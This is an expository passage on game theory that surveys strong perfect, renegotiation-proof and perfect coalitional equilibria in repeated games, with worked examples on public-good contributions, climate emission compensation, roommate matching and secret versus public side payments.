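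Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, find it inconsistent to say that the players in a two-player game can sustain cooperation but would give it up for good because one of them once cheated. Strong equilibrium does not address this problem because it tests a plan only at the start of the game. If everyone follows the plan, nobody has to carry out the punishment, so the test leaves out what the players would lose by punishing.

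Rubinstein (1980), in *Strong perfect equilibrium in supergames*, defines a strong perfect equilibrium as a plan that remains a strong equilibrium after any sequence of past moves, including moves that violate the plan. Rubinstein assumes that coalitions cannot use shared lotteries and proves that, if players care only about their long-run average payoffs, strong perfect equilibria have the same payoffs as strong equilibria.

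The running example shows why the stronger requirement can be met without loss under long-run averages. Suppose everyone keeps their tokens for two rounds after a defection and then returns to full contribution. A player who defects at every opportunity gets 2.2, 1 and 1 in turn, an average of 1.4, which is less than the 1.6 from full contribution. Punishment lowers each player's payoff by 0.6 in each of the two rounds, but a finite loss does not change a long-run average, so the group has no reason to skip it.

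The result depends on players ignoring temporary losses. Rubinstein also considers the overtaking criterion, under which players compare running totals, so a loss in a single round matters. An example in the paper shows that, under this criterion, requiring an equilibrium to withstand joint deviations after every history makes a difference.

Discounting also makes temporary losses matter, and in the running example it leaves no TU strong perfect equilibrium for any $\delta$ below 1. Such an equilibrium would have to maximize the four players' total payoff after every history, so all of them would contribute whatever had happened before. A player who always kept the token and paid nobody would then get at least 2.2 in each round. Every player would therefore need at least 2.2 in equilibrium, for a total of at least 8.8, but only 6.4 is available.

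### Punishments that benefit the punisher

A punishment can survive if someone would lose by cancelling it. Farrell and Maskin call a plan weakly renegotiation-proof if no player can ever gain by departing from it alone and it never leads to a situation that both players like less than another situation in the same plan. Permanent mutual defection fails as a punishment because both players would rather return to the cooperative stage.

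Joseph Farrell conjectured in 1983 that no cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma would be renegotiation-proof. Van Damme (1989), in *Renegotiation-proof equilibria in repeated prisoners' dilemma*, disproved this by showing that sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each of them more than they could secure alone, using punishments that benefit the punisher.

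In the two-player dilemma used earlier to illustrate mediators, mutual cooperation gives each player 4, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 6 while the other player gets 0. A player who cheats must do penance by cooperating in the next round while the other defects, after which both return to cooperation. Cheating gains 2 now and loses 4 in the next round, so a player has no incentive to cheat if $\delta$ is at least 0.5. A cheater who refuses the penance gets 1 instead of 0, but must then do it in the following round and get 0 instead of 4. The cheater therefore has no incentive to refuse if $\delta$ is at least 0.25. The other player gets 6 during the penance and has no reason to cancel it.

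Farrell and Maskin's general condition has the same form. Two patient players can sustain the payoffs $(v_1, v_2)$ if, for each player $i$, there is a pair of actions that gives the other player $j$ at least $v_j$ and gives $i$ less than $v_i$, even if $i$ plays a best response to $j$'s action.

The weak test compares a plan's possible continuations only with one another. As *Explicit Renegotiation in Repeated Games* notes, playing a one-shot Nash equilibrium in every round passes it, because the plan contains no better continuation to switch to. Universal keeping in the running example passes for this reason, although all four players would gain by moving to a cooperative plan. Strong renegotiation-proofness also compares the plan with other weakly renegotiation-proof plans, but there may be no plan that passes.

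Side payments weaken the penance. The players' total payoff is 6 during the penance and 8 under cooperation, so the cheater can offer the other player slightly more than 2 to return to cooperation at once. The cheater then gets almost 2 that round instead of 0. Cheating still gains 2 but now loses only about 2 one round later, so it is profitable for any $\delta$ below 1. A longer penance may restore deterrence, depending on how the players divide the gain from ending it early.

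A suitable penance is harder to find for four players. If $j$ players keep their tokens while the defector and everyone else contribute, each of the $j$ gains $1 - 0.4j$ compared with full contribution, which is positive only if $j$ is 1 or 2. At most two players can therefore profit from the punishment, and at least one innocent player must contribute alongside the defector and lose. A better punishment would make the defector contribute more and the others less, but the defector is already contributing every token.

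### Making up a shortfall in a climate agreement

Countries that cut emissions can make up for a shortfall, because a country that cuts too little in one period can cut more in the next. Heitzig, Lessmann and Zou (2011), in *Self-enforcing strategies to deter free-riding in the climate change mitigation game*, build a strategy called Linear Compensation on this possibility. Countries first agree on the total cut $Q^*$ that maximises their joint payoff and divide it into targets $q_i^*$. In each period, country $i$ has a liability $\ell_i$, which starts at the target, and a shortfall $d_i$ if its cut is smaller than its liability. The next period's liability is

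$$\ell_i(t+1) = q_i^* + \alpha\,\big[d_i(t) - \bar d(t)\big],$$

where $\bar d$ is the average shortfall of all countries and $\alpha$ is a compensation factor. The strategy is always to meet one's liability. A country that falls short therefore has to do more next time and the others do less, but the total stays at $Q^*$.

Suppose four countries each have a target of 10 units of cuts. A unit costs 1, and at the agreed total another unit brings each country a benefit of 0.25. The compensation factor is 1.2. Country A cuts only 6 units in the first period and then returns to the strategy.

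| | Cut in period 1 | Shortfall | Liability in period 2 | Liability in period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 6 | 4 | 13.6 | 10 |
| Countries B, C and D, each | 10 | 0 | 8.8 | 10 |
| Total | 36 | 4 | 40 | 40 |

Country A saves 4 and loses at least 1 in benefits, so it gains at most 3. In the second period it must cut an extra 3.6 at a cost of 3.6, which outweighs the gain if $\delta$ is above 0.83.

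The same threshold applies to a pair. If A and B both fall short by 4, they save 8 and lose at least 4 in benefits, so they gain at most 4. Their joint liability rises by 4.8, and this extra cost outweighs the gain if $\delta$ is above 0.83. Heitzig and colleagues show that with equal benefits a factor of at least $1/\delta$ is enough for every group. Unlike in the running example, single players are no harder to deter than groups here, because a larger group also bears a smaller share of the compensation for its own shortfall.

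The other countries respond gradually to one that keeps falling short. If A cut 6 in every period, the other three would reduce their cuts from 10 each to 8.8, then 7.7, then 6.7. They never have to threaten to stop all cuts for good.

The countries would also not all agree to renegotiate the punishment, because total cuts are optimal after every history and any change of plan that helped one country would hurt another. Heitzig and colleagues prove that no group can raise its joint payoff by any finite or infinite series of shortfalls, so the strategy is a strong equilibrium after every history, even with transferable utility. They contrast it with the Kyoto Protocol's rule, which added 1.3 times a country's shortfall to its next liability and left other countries' liabilities unchanged. In the example, that rule would raise total liabilities to 45.2, which is above the optimum, so the countries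 would have a reason to waive the extra cuts. It would also leave a country that never met its liabilities unpunished.

The proof relies on a limit to what a group can save by falling short. This limit is exact if every unit costs the same. Heitzig and colleagues also apply it to unit costs that rise with the total, with countries sharing the total cost in proportion to their cuts, but there the limit can fail. Suppose the total cost is $Q^2$, so that a country pays $q_i Q$. If the total is 2 and a country lowers its cut from 0.5 to 0.4, it saves 0.24, while the limit is 0.2. The country saves more than the limit because its shortfall also lowers the unit cost of its remaining cuts, and the saving grows with its liability. If each of four countries receives a constant benefit of 1 per unit, a country whose liability has risen far enough gains by falling short again, whatever the compensation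 factor.

The strategy's guarantee also assumes that a country can owe any amount and that the others can reduce their emission cuts without limit, even to the point of emitting more than they otherwise would. If contributions are bounded, deterrence depends on costs, benefits and patience. Heitzig and colleagues leave the choice of targets to prior negotiation, because their strategy can stabilise any division of the optimal total in which no group would want to contribute more than its joint target.

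### Groups that cannot commit to the future

Aumann and Rubinstein let a deviating group commit its members to a course of action for all later rounds, even if they would later prefer another. Ali and Liu (2020), in *Conventions and Coalitions in Repeated Games*, assume instead that a group can agree only on what to do in the current round. In later versions, titled *Coalitions in Repeated Games*, they call a plan a perfect coalitional equilibrium if no group can ever make all its members better off by such an agreement, given what the plan prescribes afterwards.

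The threat to stop contributing forever fails this test however patient the players are. During the punishment, all four players can agree to contribute for one round, which gives them 1.6 each instead of 1, and at worst the same punishment then resumes. Ali and Liu prove that a plan in which players always act alike can pass only if the best symmetric outcome is in the core of the single-round game. This condition rules out such plans in every prisoner's dilemma.

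Plans that treat players differently can prevent group deviations, because a group needs the consent of all its members to deviate, so the plan has to deter only one of them. Ali and Liu illustrate this with three people who choose roommates every month, when only two can share a room.

| | Shares with Ann | Shares with Bella | Shares with Carol | Alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's payoff | – | 3 | 2 | 1 |
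| Bella's payoff | 2 | – | 3 | 1 |
| Carol's payoff | 3 | 2 | – | 1 |

If the game lasts only one month, no arrangement is stable. If Ann and Bella share, Bella and Carol would both gain by sharing instead. In the repeated game, the players can plan that if Bella and Carol do this, Ann and Carol will share from the next month on, leaving Bella alone. Bella would then get 3 once and 1 every month afterwards, instead of 2 every month, so she refuses if $\delta$ is at least 0.5. Carol would agree to the switch, but she cannot share with Bella without Bella's consent. A similar threat against Ann protects the arrangement in which Ann and Carol share.

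The plan singles out one member of the group, whom Ali and Liu call a scapegoat, and punishes that member as it would a lone deviator, while the others go unpunished. If players are patient enough and no players' interests coincide exactly, such plans can sustain any feasible payoffs that give each player more than that player could secure alone, so deterring groups is no harder than deterring individuals.

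Players whose interests coincide exactly cannot be divided in this way. In one of Ali and Liu's examples, two players each get 1 from one pair of actions and 0 from any other. The only perfect coalitional equilibrium gives both players 1 in every round, however patient they are. But if another pair of actions gives one player a tiny gain and the other an equally tiny loss, patient players can also get payoffs close to 0 in equilibrium.

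In the running example, the players' interests differ because each would like the others to contribute more. Patient players can therefore sustain payoffs of 1.6 each, but also 1.1 each. The four players could improve on 1.1 in any given round, but the plan would then punish one of them for taking part. Aumann's concept lets the players replace the whole plan with a better one, but this concept does not, so cooperation is only one of many possible outcomes.

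### Public and secret payments

Ali and Liu show that the members who gain can solve the group's problem by compensating the scapegoat with side payments, but only if outsiders cannot see them. When all payments are public, the plan can make the choice of scapegoat depend on who paid whom. Patient players can then sustain every feasible division that gives each of them more than they could secure alone.

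In one example, a firm buys 10 units per period from two suppliers who produce at no cost. Each unit is worth $1 to the firm, and either supplier can provide all 10. In the core of the one-period game, the firm keeps all $10, because it could replace any supplier who earned something. Suppose the game is repeated with $\delta = 2/3$ and the plan gives the firm $4 and each supplier $3 per period.

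If the firm and one supplier consider a deal that leaves out the other supplier, at least one of them will refuse it. If the deal gives the firm at least 4 in that period, the plan switches permanently to the core, where suppliers earn nothing. The supplier can then make at most 6 from the deal, which is worth 2 per period on average, so the supplier refuses. If the deal gives the firm less than 4, the plan continues as before, so the firm refuses.

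Such a plan is impossible if nobody else can see how the firm and the supplier split the money. Suppose any separate deal leads to the core. The firm can give the supplier all 10 in the current period and keep all the surplus afterwards. On average, the supplier gets 3.33 instead of 3 and the firm gets 6.67 instead of 4, so both accept. No other plan helps, because a group that can pay in secret acts like a single player and can always obtain the total it could secure by itself. Here, each pair can secure 10, so only the core remains.

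The June 2026 version applies this to wages. If firms and workers keep wages private, repetition adds no outcomes beyond the core of the single-period labour market. If past wages are public, patient players can sustain a wide range of wages. When workers are plentiful, public wages let them enforce higher pay than competition would give them. When workers are scarce, public wages help firms hold pay down together.

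The same theorem shows how secrecy affects a group of contributors in the running example. Suppose all four players are patient and get the same payoff.

| Groups that can pay in secret | Equal payoffs that the players can sustain |
|---|---|
| None | above 1, up to 1.6 |
| Pairs | above 1, up to 1.6 |
| Pairs and groups of three | above 1.2, up to 1.6 |
| All groups, including all four players | none |

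Secret payments among three players rule out poor outcomes, because three players can secure 3.6 by themselves and will not accept less. If all four can pay one another in secret, they can secure 6.4 after any history, so they always return to full contribution, even after a defection. Each player could then keep the token in every round and still receive the others' contributions, so no plan is stable. The same contradiction ruled out a TU strong perfect equilibrium.
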